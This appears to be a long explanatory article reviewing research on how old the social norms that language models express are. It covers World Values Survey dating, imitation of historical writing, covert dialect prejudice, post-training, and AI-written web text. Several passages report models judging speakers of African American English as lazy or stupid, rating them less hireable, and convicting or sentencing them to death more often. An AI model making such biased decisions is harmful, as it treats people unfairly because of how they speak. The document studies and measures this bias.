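expected approval = sum of *w*(prompt) × *a*

where *w*(prompt) is a period's share of the text that resembles the prompt. Suppose that old text makes up 5% of a corpus and approves of some conduct 20% of the time, while the rest approves 70% of the time. If the prompt gives no hint of a date, expected approval is

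0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 70% = 67.5%

which is only 2.5 points below the figure for recent text. If the prompt imitates a Victorian letter, and 80% of the text that resembles it is old, expected approval drops to

0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 70% = 30%

Fine-tuning on old text alone would push the answer towards 20% whatever the prompt looked like. These figures are invented, and post-training could change all of them, but they illustrate how a model could learn old norms thoroughly from a small share of its corpus and still rarely express them to someone who writes in the style of 2026.

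There is some evidence of this for spelling, though not for norms. Kocur tested two modern Polish models on a group of words whose spelling was standardized in 1918. Both used the modern spelling more than 95% of the time, even when the prompt was labeled as an excerpt from a 1905 newspaper. After four real passages from the period, one model used the modern spelling 45% of the time and the other 77%.

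None of these experiments measured how a model's norms change as the share of old text in its pretraining corpus rises, for example from 1% to 5% to 20%. The smallest share that makes a noticeable difference is unknown, and so is the effect of the few percent that old print might plausibly supply. Levine and colleagues could test this by training several more twin models on different mixtures of their two corpora, one from before 1931 and one from the modern web, and asking each model what people ought to do.

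## Which year's norms do current models express?

Outsiders cannot retrain a company's largest models on text from different periods, so they have to estimate such a model's effective date from its answers. One way is to ask the model the questions from a survey that pollsters have repeated over many years and see which year's results its answers match best. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) did this in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. They used the four waves of the World Values Survey that ran from about 1999 to 2023 and 40 countries that had taken part in at least three of them, which gave 134 combinations of country and wave.

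### A map of values

They used a two-dimensional map of national values devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. A country scores high if its people attach less importance to God, feel less national pride, find abortion easier to justify, don't want more respect for authority, and would rather teach children independence and determination than faith and obedience. The other dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. A country scores high if its people find homosexuality easier to justify, trust strangers, sign petitions, call themselves happy, and care more about free speech and a say in government than about order and rising prices.

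To place a country, Daryani and colleagues put every question on a common scale:

score = (country's average answer − average of all respondents) / standard deviation of all respondents

Answers to the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), averaged 3.58 with a standard deviation of 3.21. A country averaging 5.0 would score (5.0 − 3.58) / 3.21 = 0.44. The sign was reversed for questions where a high answer meant traditional or survival values, and the scores were then averaged for each dimension. The typical country lies 0.40 units from the center of the map.

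Only some of the survey questions are about social norms. The question of whether abortion can be justified concerns an injunctive norm, but the question about happiness doesn't concern a norm. The survey also lacked usable answers to some questions for nine countries, including the question about homosexuality in Egypt, Iraq, Morocco, Peru and Turkey.

### Three ways of asking

Daryani and colleagues asked each model to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each answer, repeated every question ten times and averaged the results. They did not ask for the models' own opinions, so a model's advice about abortion or obedience could follow a different standard from its estimates of what people in a country value.

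The first prompt described the population only as "a population of adults", the second named a country, and the third named a country and the year of one of its surveys.

When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey, further than the typical country is from the center. Those answers resembled what the same models said about Argentina and Uruguay and, for three of the four models, the United States, rather than a neutral average of humanity. When the prompt named the country, the average distance fell to between 0.15 and 0.24. The models were most accurate about Iran and least accurate about Thailand, and four of the five countries they placed worst were in East and Southeast Asia.

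### Finding the nearest survey

The second prompt, which names a country but no year, shows which period a model defaults to. Daryani and colleagues measured the distance from the model's answer to each of the country's surveys, and called the nearest survey the model's *implicit anchor*. The lag is the number of years between the anchor and the country's latest survey. Chile's last two surveys were in 2012 and 2018, so a model whose answer for Chile is closest to the 2012 results has a lag of six years. The researchers excluded Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus because values there had changed so little that the surveys are hard to tell apart.

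| Model | Average distance from latest survey | Countries where the latest survey fits best | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 56% | 4.5 years |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 36% | 7.0 years |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 42% | 6.0 years |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 58% | 4.7 years |

The measured lag of seven years overstates how out of date Claude's picture of the world is. A lag can't be negative, because the data includes nothing later than the latest survey. Errors that put a country nearer an old survey therefore add years to the average, and no errors subtract years to offset them. Even a perfectly up-to-date model with some random error would show a lag.

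Some of the lag could be noise. Picking one of each country's surveys at random would select the latest one 30% of the time and give an average lag of about eight years. Claude's results, 36% and 7.0 years, are not much better. Its answers were on average 0.180 units from the latest survey and 0.184 from the one before, so its result mostly means that its answers don't clearly match any one survey. Gemini and Qwen did much better than chance, so their answers lean towards the latest survey.

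A model can have a short lag without being well informed. Qwen was the least accurate of the four models, yet its lag was nearly as short as Gemini's. It placed countries too far towards the secular end of one dimension and the self-expression end of the other, which are the directions most countries have been moving in. A model that makes this error for every country will often come close to the latest survey results, however accurate its information about the country.

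The other models also look only partly old-fashioned. Claude, Gemini and GPT each placed countries slightly too far towards traditional values, by about 0.05 units. But Claude and GPT also placed them too far towards self-expression, so they were behind the latest survey on one dimension and beyond it on the other. An anchor year combines both errors into a single date. The anchor year can also reflect whose views a model predicts best. In *SocioBench*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that on two of ten survey topics, models predicted the answers of people over 55 better than those of some younger groups.

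### An earlier comparison of three waves

An earlier study using the same survey had a more reassuring result. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) asked models how people might answer 75 questions that appeared in each of the last three waves. When the prompt named no country or year, the models' answers agreed best with the latest wave.

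Their measure of agreement takes account of how far apart two answers are. "Strongly agree" is nearer to "agree" than to "strongly disagree", so they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps each has to move. For a set of questions,

alignment = average of [1 − distance / (number of options − 1)]

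Suppose a question has four options. A model predicts 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the real answers are 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. Moving 20% of the answers from the first option to the third takes two steps, so the distance is 0.20 × 2 = 0.40. Alignment on that question is 1 − 0.40 / 3 = 0.87. GPT-5, the best model tested, averaged 0.862 across 66 countries on a larger set of 144 questions from the latest wave. A model can therefore score this high and still make errors of about this size on a typical question.

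The comparison between waves rests on few countries. Liu and colleagues kept a country only if its alignment with the model was within 0.02 of its alignment with the average of all human answers. Six countries met this criterion for GPT-5, including Japan, Argentina and Uruguay, and seven did for DeepSeek-R1. They excluded three of the eight models because fewer than five countries met it.

The filter also biases the comparison toward the result Liu and colleagues found, because they applied it to data from the latest wave. Most models matched most countries less well than the human average did, so the filter tends to select countries that a model happened to match unusually well in that wave. Some of that chance agreement would disappear in any other wave, even if the model were no closer to recent opinion than to older opinion. Liu and colleagues suggest that models match recent opinion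 because of recent raters in post-training and the growth of social media, but they did not test either explanation.

Both studies have another weakness. The results of the World Values Survey are public, and many books and articles discuss them. A model may have learned what Germans told pollsters in 2018 from a table of survey results rather than from what Germans write. If so, it could do well on these tests and still have absorbed much older norms from the rest of its training text.

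### How both findings can be true

Daryani and colleagues agree with Liu and colleagues about the average. When they averaged distances over all countries, the latest survey fitted all four models best, and older surveys fitted progressively worse. The lags appear only when each country is matched separately to its best-fitting survey.

An invented example shows how this works. Take ten countries where approval of some conduct was 50% in 2006, 60% in 2012 and 70% in 2018. A model answers 68% for six of them and 63% for the other four. Its average distance from the surveys is

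- 2018: (6 × 2 + 4 × 7) / 10 = 4 points
- 2012: (6 × 8 + 4 × 3) / 10 = 6 points
- 2006: (6 × 18 + 4 × 13) / 10 = 16 points

Overall, the model's answers are clearly closest to the latest survey. In four countries they are closer to the 2012 survey, which gives a lag of six years there and 2.4 years on average. The method is very coarse because the surveys are six years apart. An answer of 66% counts as fully up to date, while 64% counts as six years old.

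### The latest survey is old too

Neither study measured how far the norms that models express are from those of the present. In the data that Daryani and colleagues used, the latest American survey is from 2017 and the latest Indian one is from 2023. The most common year for a country's latest survey is 2018. They published their results in September 2026, so for a typical country a lag of zero means agreement with opinion from eight years earlier.

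In the invented example, suppose approval has risen to 80% since the survey. The model's average answer of 66% is then 14 points below the current figure, but comparing it with the survey would show a gap of only 4 points.

Three of the four models put countries further towards self-expression than those countries' latest surveys did. If the countries have kept moving in that direction since 2018, part of this apparent error may be an accurate picture of 2026. The survey can't be used to check this until its next wave is available.

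Adding the lag to the age of the survey would be a mistake, because noise inflates the lag and the survey's date is only when pollsters last asked the question. For Claude, a lag of 7.0 years and a survey from 2018 would give an unreliable estimate of about 2011.

### About half of the real change

The third prompt, which names a country and a year, tests whether a model has learned how a society has changed. If it has, its answers for 2000 and 2018 should differ as much as the survey results from those years.

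The models understated change in the ten countries where norms had moved steadily in one direction, including Germany, Brazil, Taiwan and Turkey. Claude's answers typically showed 45% of the real change in these countries, Gemini's 56%, GPT's 58% and Qwen's 68%. In the four countries where little had changed, all the models showed more change than the surveys did, but four countries are too few to prove a pattern.

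The models usually got the general direction right, moving within 90 degrees of the real change for 83% to 92% of the countries whose values had moved. But nearly all the countries moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could get most of them right by applying the same trend everywhere.

Daryani and colleagues tested whether the models' answers reflected when each country had changed. They compared the change in a model's answers from one period to the next with the real change over the same years, then shuffled the model's changes between periods and compared again. If a model's answers reflect that a country changed mostly between 2005 and 2012, shuffling should worsen the match. Shuffling consistently worsened the match only for Gemini. For Claude and GPT, the result depended on which countries the test included. Shuffling made no difference for Qwen, although its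 answers moved further over time than any other model's. Qwen seems to have applied a general modernizing trend rather than the history of particular countries.

Adding the latest survey year to the question changed every model's average distance from that survey by less than 0.01 units, so it did not correct the lag. We wouldn't expect a large effect, since a question in the present tense already refers to roughly that period. But it means a user can't update an outdated answer just by adding a recent date.

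### When values turn back

Six countries reversed direction during the period: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Reversals are a good test because a model can't get them right by extrapolating steady modernization.

Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Four models and six countries gave 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. The models made seven sharp turns, but only four covered enough distance: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. At Zimbabwe's turning point in 2012, Claude changed direction by 150 degrees, close to the real 146, but covered only 19% of the distance.

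Even seven sharp turns is fewer than chance would produce. If a model moved in random directions, a third of its turns, or eight out of 24, would be sharper than 120 degrees. Qwen made no sharp turns, as we would expect of a model that follows a general trend.

These failures don't prove that the models lack the information. Daryani and colleagues point out that a model may have learned a country's history even if simply putting a date in the prompt doesn't bring it out.

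### Writing as if it were 1913

A model whose answers change too little over time will also make the past look too much like the present. The surveys only go back a few decades, but literary scholars have found the same problem over longer periods.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it when each book had appeared, and asked it to continue in the same style. To date the results, they trained a version of RoBERTa to estimate when a text was published. Its estimates for the real books peaked in the early twentieth century, while those for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first.

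Showing the model more examples didn't help. The researchers measured the gap between the two sets of estimated dates with a statistic that is zero when the sets are identical. It was 0.310 with one example in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty. A tiny model they trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 scored 0.006. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on about two thousand passages from the period reduced the gap to 0.002.

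Sounding like a person of the time is easier than thinking like one, so the researchers also tested content. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now see differently, such as Alsace, which was then German, and beriberi, which doctors often blamed on a fungus. Other passages were about non-European places, which writers of the time tended to describe with racial generalizations. Expert readers then saw four answers to the same question and tried to pick out the one that was a real passage.

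| Source of the answer | How often readers picked it as the real one |
|---|---|
| Real passage, 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on the period | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% |

Fine-tuning on about 200 passages, for $29.50, made the answers far more convincing, but readers still preferred the real thing.

The same researchers first asked readers whether each answer was plausible for 1914, but this worked badly. Readers had to decide, for example, how ethnocentric a writer of that year ought to sound. They agreed on 79% of the answers, which is only moderate agreement when most of the verdicts are "plausible". Modern readers' judgments of a model's historical norms may therefore be unreliable, since readers have their own preconceptions about what people used to think.

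### Newer models and the problem of caricature

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. The Chronologic benchmark of September 2026 has 866 questions. In the hardest, a model must write something that a particular kind of person might have written between 1831 and 1930. Some of these call for a line of dialogue, which requires a sense of the manners of the time, such as how young people spoke to their parents.

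Underwood and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers read on average as 79 years too recent. The error was 27 years for GPT-4.1 and four years for GPT-6 Astra. Prompting now works well for imitating a period's style, and the 2025 finding no longer holds for the best models.

Content has improved more slowly. On the writing questions, where real passages would average about 90 points, GPT-4o scored 26, GPT-4.1 scored 44, and the best models reached about 71. A language model judged the writing, but in a check it agreed with human readers about as often as they agreed with each other.

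Some of the remaining faults are the opposite of modernization. The newest models exaggerate whatever differs most from present-day norms. Their female characters can be too pious, and their dialogue has too many *thees* and *thous*. The dates are therefore a misleading guide to norms, because a passage can combine the vocabulary of 1884 with a modern caricature of the period's morals.

Ordinary phrases can also introduce modern assumptions. An 1888 medical textbook calls the heartbeat "the real cause" of blood flow. A modern model called it "the primary driver", an expression that was rare before 1960 and allows for other causes. Small changes in wording like this could also change the meaning of a moral judgment, and a reader would probably not notice.

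The better models seem to contain more historical information than their writing shows. When Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models the real passages next to the models' own weak answers, the models picked the real one 71% to 84% of the time. This fits Daryani and colleagues' suggestion that a model may contain historical information that a simple prompt fails to bring out.

### Weather reports without their dates

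In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) removed every mention of a date from German weather reports written between 1500 and 2000 to test whether models' errors about the past depend on knowing the date. They asked six models to rate the temperature each report described from −3 to +3, and compared the ratings with an index compiled by climate historians. The study is about facts, not norms, but it has an expert benchmark covering five centuries, which studies of norms usually lack.

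All six models' ratings became too warm as the reports became more recent. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated reports from the sixteenth century 0.33 points too cold on average, and those from 1900 to 1949 about 1.01 points too warm. The error rose by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century, depending on the model. The trend is real but small, and the report's year explains only 1% to 5% of the variation in the errors.

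Creanga and Dinu then deleted four-digit years and phrases such as *Anno Domini* and retested four of the models. The trend hardly changed. Gemini's error rose by 0.35 points per century instead of 0.34, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.12 instead of 0.13. They conclude that the models apply a present-day expectation of warmth regardless of date cues in the text.

The pattern doesn't quite fit that explanation. A model that expected modern warmth everywhere should also overestimate the temperature in the oldest reports, but all six models rated those reports too cold. If the error still grows with the date after the dates are removed, the models must be responding to something else that changed over the centuries. Old spelling is an obvious candidate, and Creanga and Dinu mention two others they left in the text, abbreviated years and the format of modern statistical reports. Words for cold and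 warmth may also have changed their meaning. The experiment shows that deleting dates isn't enough to remove an error linked to a text's age, but it is weaker evidence that models interpret the past by present-day conditions.

### Behind the present and ahead of the past

A model could be out of date about today's norms and too modern about those of 1999. Most of a web corpus comes from between those dates, which can pull the model's answers about both towards the middle.

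The prompt-dependent average used earlier for the Victorian letter shows how. Suppose, for illustration, that naming a year gives text from that year a weight *w* of 50%, and that the approval rate in the rest of the corpus is 60%. The model's answer is then halfway between that year's approval rate and 60%.

| Year in the prompt | Approval in that year's text | Expected approval from the model | Error |
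|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 30% | 45% | 15 points too high |
| 2026 | 80% | 70% | 10 points too low |

Real approval rose by 50 points, and the model's answers rise by 25. In this simple model, the share of real change that appears in the answers always equals *w*. The 45% to 68% that Daryani and colleagues measured would mean that the year in the prompt controlled about half of the answer and text from other years supplied the rest.

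Averaging can't explain everything, because an average always lies between the figures that go into it. It can't explain why a model would make a Victorian woman more pious than Victorian writing did. This may partly be because a prompt about 1884 also makes a model draw on later writing about the 1880s, such as historical novels and school lessons, which exaggerates what now seems strange. Averaging also can't explain why a model would place a country higher on self-expression than every figure in the corpus, as three of the models may have done. Post-training could explain this if the raters or developers held more liberal views than the people surveyed. Daryani and colleagues tested only finished models, so they can't separate the effect of old text from that of later training.

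## Can older stereotypes survive beneath up-to-date answers?

Researchers date models with surveys that name their subject openly, but people often give pollsters one norm and act on another. An employer may sincerely say that race shouldn't matter in hiring and still think less of an applicant because of how she talks. The first is a *stated* norm, which people give when asked, and the second is an *implicit* norm, which shows only in their judgments. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same split in language models. The models' stated views of African Americans were closest to those in a survey from 2012, and their implicit views were closest to those in a survey from 1933.

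### One sentence in two dialects

Since about 1960, linguists have studied attitudes by playing recordings in two dialects and asking listeners what each speaker is like. If the content is the same, a difference in the answers should come from attitudes to the people who talk that way. Linguists call this the matched guise technique, and Hofmann and colleagues named their written version *matched guise probing*.

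One tweet in their collection, in African American English, begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The standard English version begins "I am so happy" and means the same thing. The researchers put each version into a phrase such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model found various adjectives as the next word. Neither version mentions race. They did this with 2,019 pairs of tweets and gave each adjective *x* a score:

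score(*x*) = average of log [*P*(*x* after African American English) / *P*(*x* after standard English)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after the dialect version and 0.2% after the standard one, the ratio is 1.5 and the score is its natural logarithm, 0.41. A positive score means the model associates the word more with the dialect. Results were broadly similar for unpaired tweets on different subjects.

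Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Comparing models with old surveys

Hofmann and colleagues compared language models with surveys in which Americans chose from a list the five adjectives that best described an ethnic group. Psychologists ran the first three surveys in 1933, 1951 and 1969, and others ran a fourth in 2012. For each survey, Hofmann and colleagues checked how high a model ranked that year's top five adjectives.

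The associations with African American English agreed most with the 1933 survey. Agreement fell with each later survey and was near chance for 2012. When the researchers used the words "Black" and "White" instead of dialect, the order reversed and agreement was highest for 2012.

The prejudice also affected decisions. The models matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard speakers. For murder, they sentenced 27.7% of dialect speakers to death, compared with 22.8% of standard speakers.

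An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the top adjectives. The last two columns show how many also appear in the 1933 and 2012 surveys.

| Source | Five strongest associations | In 1933 list | In 2012 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid | 5 | 2 |
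| People, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, from dialect | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, from dialect | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, from dialect | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4, race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | 0 | 0 |

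The match with 1933 is clear in the three older models but not in the two newer ones. GPT-4's top five adjectives overlap more with those from 2012 than with those from 1933. Hofmann and colleagues left GPT-4 out of the comparison by year because OpenAI's interface did not provide all the probabilities they needed. Five adjectives are a crude summary of a full ranking, but they are a reason not to assume that the 1933 match extends to later models.

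The evidence for dating the stated views to 2012 is even weaker, because their agreement with any of the surveys was almost never better than chance. GPT-4's answers about African Americans are more flattering than those Americans gave in any of the surveys.

### Did old text cause this?

The models probably did not learn these stereotypes from writing of the 1930s. T5 was trained on C4, which seems to consist mostly of pages from the 2010s, and GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, so neither collection can have contained much text from 1933. Hofmann and colleagues could not test this explanation because they did not vary the age of the training text.

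Hofmann and colleagues themselves blame the web. One of their examples is "mock ebonics", in which people parody African American English for laughs. A joke posted in 2015 could teach a model to associate the dialect with stupidity as well as a book from 1933 could. Filtering may have made this worse for T5. C4's blocklist removed much of the genuine African American English, so parodies could make up a larger share of what the model saw. (Nobody has counted them.)

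Three of the top five adjectives in the 1933 survey are insults, so any model that ranks insults highly after reading dialect will agree with that survey, whatever the source of its prejudice. The models did not reproduce the other two adjectives, "musical" and "religious", and they added "dirty" and "rude", which are in none of the surveys' top fives. "Very negative" might describe these associations more accurately than "old".

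The surveys also had people describe African Americans, while the probing had models describe someone who writes in a certain way. By 2012, most Americans would have been uncomfortable telling a researcher that a racial group was lazy or stupid, but they might still have thought so about whoever wrote a particular tweet. In a 2024 experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners rated a Black speaker giving an alibi as more criminal and less educated when the speaker used African American English. If people in 2012 had described whoever wrote these tweets, they might have chosen adjectives much like the models'. The models' implicit norms would then be no older than their stated ones.

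### The gap in newer models

The gap between stated and implicit views persists in models released after 2024, though later studies disagree about its size. The largest of these studies, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with yes-or-no questions about short texts. When Törnberg replaced a typically White name in a biography with a typically Black one, the models judged the person hireable 3.1 percentage points more often on average. When he rewrote a self-introduction in African American English, they judged the writer hireable 30.5 points less often. The direction of each shift was the same in all 19 models.

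The effect of names is the opposite of that found in studies of human employers, who call back fewer applicants with minority names. Törnberg suspects that post-training has overcorrected the kind of bias auditors check for most often. Even with names, some older stereotypes remained. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average.

The dialect result is based on only 15 introductions, which Törnberg built from a list of dialect features. They may contain more of these features than people normally use, and Hofmann and colleagues found that denser dialect produced stronger stereotypes. The models also rated the dialect texts 77 points lower for professional tone. Törnberg sees no linguistic basis for that rating, but many employers today would also consider the texts less professional, so a model could have learned it from recent career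 advice. The drop in perceived intelligence, 18 points on average, is harder to explain as a matter of etiquette.

Abdullah and Orji (2026) found much smaller effects in a study of housing. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, they used matched guise probing on ten open-weight models (models anyone can download) with adjectives that matter to landlords, neighbors and roommates. Negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after African American English than after standard English. All ten models showed the bias when judging a possible roommate. But the dialect shifts were only modestly larger than those caused by swapping a trivial detail, such as whether someone likes red or blue.

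Abdullah and Orji also found signs of a different cause. After Nigerian Pidgin text, the models rated a roommate as more likely to be "loud" and also more likely to be "quiet", which no stereotype would predict. The models may have been worse at handling unfamiliar text. Average perplexity was 243 for African American English, 195 for Nigerian Pidgin and 71 for standard American English. For Nigerian Standard English it was 46, and the models linked that variety with negative adjectives less than they did standard American English. The correlation between perplexity and negative associations was 0.92, but it rests on four points, one per variety.

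Unfamiliarity with African American English can't fully explain the models' stereotypes about its speakers. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted the dialect better than smaller ones did, yet showed stronger stereotypes. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text also suggested that the stereotypes didn't come only from a general bias against nonstandard writing.

Stating the subject openly does not always reduce bias, either. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. DeepSeek-V3's bias was on average 52% larger when it saw both dialect versions of a tweet together than when it rated them separately. In these side-by-side comparisons, telling DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model which dialect each tweet was in increased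 the bias further. The apparent contradiction with Hofmann and colleagues may arise because the label named a dialect rather than a race, and post-training may have dealt mainly with race.

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) is closer to the original contrast and covers more than dialect. On questions that gave too little information for a fair answer, all eight open-weight models in its main comparison were more biased when the text only hinted at a person's group than when it named the group.

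These studies support the existence of a gap in recent models, but none repeated the comparison with the surveys of 1933 to 2012, so they don't show how old the implicit stereotypes are.

### What post-training changes

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. They rated each model's top five adjectives from −2 (very unfavorable) to 2 (very favorable). When the prompt named the race, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. (The journal version omits the minus sign, but its test statistic is consistent only with the negative value.) When the prompt used dialect, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance.

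Post-training can't explain the whole gap, because RoBERTa and T5 had one too, and neither was trained on human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues think filters on the training text had already removed much of the open racism. The text itself could also contain the same gap, if people write politely about race but rudely about dialect.

Barnhart, Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Aligning to What?* by doing the post-training themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral on human preferences, using three different methods for Llama. The pattern of the models' associations with dialect speakers changed little, while their associations with named racial groups shifted more easily. But the starting point differed from the one Hofmann and colleagues describe. Llama 3 associated the dialect with both very good and very bad traits, and all the models had unfavorable associations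 with African Americans even when the prompt named them.

The mathematics of preference training suggests why one kind of view might move and not the other. In a common form of it, developers maximize a reward while penalizing the model for straying from the base model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result:

new probability = base probability × *e*^(*β* × reward) / total for all answers

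Here *β* sets how strongly the reward changes the model's answers. Suppose a base model gives an older view in 40% of its answers and a newer one in 60%. If the newer view receives one more point of reward and *β* is 3, its weight is multiplied by about 20 and its share rises to 97%. If both views receive the same reward, the extra factor cancels out and the split stays at 40 to 60. According to Hofmann and colleagues, common feedback datasets have no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The reward would then do little to change how the model judges them.

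Training a model on some questions also changes its answers to others. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of six cultural divides, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side in nearly all their answers to new questions, even about work and family, which the training had left out. Why, then, would training on questions about race not carry over to dialect?

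Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) offer a possible answer in *Aligned but Blind*, which compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. When asked whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative words, the base model agreed 49.6% of the time and the post-trained model 8.1%. But when the models were asked to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the share of pairings biased against "black" rose from 64.1% in the base model to 91.4% in the post-trained one. An unbiased model would score 50%. Looking inside smaller versions of the models, the researchers found that the post-trained one tended to treat the two words as colors rather than races, so its safeguards against racism may not have activated.

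If the model was processing the words as colors, though, the 91.4% is poor evidence of what it associates with Black people. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the color words, the figure was 38.5%, a bias in the other direction. That resembles Törnberg's results, where post-trained models favored Black names and penalized dialect.

Post-training can also introduce prejudice. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, the programs that learn to predict which answers human raters prefer, often gave lower scores to text in African American English than to matching text in mainstream English. A chatbot could therefore pick up some of its dialect prejudice from ratings collected in the 2020s, no matter how recent its corpus was.

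Post-training seems to have preserved a political leaning already present in the base model of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its data and intermediate versions. Ceron and colleagues found 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in its main pretraining corpus, 6.28 in the example answers for the first stage of post-training, and 4.46 in the preference data for the next. Although the post-training data were more skewed, the base model already leaned left, as the finished model does. Pretraining could therefore have set the direction, but nobody has tested how the same base model would have turned out with balanced post-training data.

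### What this means for dating a model

A questionnaire given to a finished model measures its stated norms after post-training has acted on them. In the worked example, the base model gave the newer view 60% of the time. If surveys found 60% support for that view in 2012 and 70% in 2018, the base model would match 2012. The post-trained model, at 97%, would show more support than any of the surveys. A researcher who tested only the finished model might conclude that its corpus was very recent, even though post-training had not changed the corpus.

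Post-training could also distort what a model reports about the past. As Dierking and colleagues trained their models harder towards one side, the models became worse at answering from the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognize which answers belonged to it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability. A chatbot that gives too modern a picture of 1999 may likewise have come from a base model that could describe that year better.

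It is only a possibility that older stereotypes survive beneath commercial chatbots' up-to-date answers. Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on one-sided data and caution that their setup does not describe deployed models, which learn from many goals at once. The researchers who dated models with the World Values Survey asked them to estimate other people's answers, a task that may be less sensitive to this kind of training than arguing for a view.

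Tests of implicit norms avoid some of these problems, but so far they can't date a model's norms more accurately. Researchers can compare stated norms with decades of surveys, but for judgments of dialect they would need people in different years to rate the same tweets with the same adjectives. A first round of ratings now would at least show whether the models' associations are older than their users'.

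## How much web text is now written by AI, and where is it?

People wrote nearly all the text on the web until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. AI-written pages have since become common, and they can contain assumptions older than their dates suggest. Their effect on a training corpus depends on how many there are and what share of them developers keep.

The most thorough count is by Adam Visokay, Soumyakanti Pan and colleagues, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026. Each page had at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), as did 58% of the archive's pages. They counted every page with text that a language model had generated or revised.

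An estimated 23.6% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained AI-written text, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

### Where the AI-written pages are

Visokay and colleagues also compared pages grouped by their website's PageRank, a score that is high for sites with many links from other well-linked sites.

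| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Share with AI-written text |
|---|---|
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |
| In English only | 32.8% |
| In English and another language | 20.2% |
| With no English | 17.0% |
| On .com sites | 29.5% |
| On .org sites | 14.6% |
| On .edu sites | 6.1% |
| On .gov sites | 5.8% |
| With 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| With fewer than 150 words | 15.2% |

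The most central of the six groups has only about 900 sites, including those of WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The least central group makes up 90% of all sites. The two least central groups include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. Together, these two groups hold 71% of the pages and account for 79% of the growth in AI-written pages since December 2021.

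The range hardly changed when the researchers gave every group the same mix of languages, domain types and page lengths. It was then 11.1% to 26.7%, so the lower share of AI-written text on central sites doesn't seem to be explained by differences such as having fewer pages in English. Common Crawl favors well-linked sites when it chooses pages, so its crawls may contain less AI-written text than the web as a whole.

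The figure for pages with no English is the least certain in the table. In tests, the detector caught only 36% of AI-written text in other languages, and the test texts came from models from about 2023. Alternative calculations gave figures from 13% to 18%, and the share was higher for English in all of them.

The sample also leaves out pages behind logins and most short posts, and it treats a comment thread as a single document. People often express everyday norms in this kind of writing, but the study can't show how much of it now comes from AI.

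### Why raw detector counts mislead

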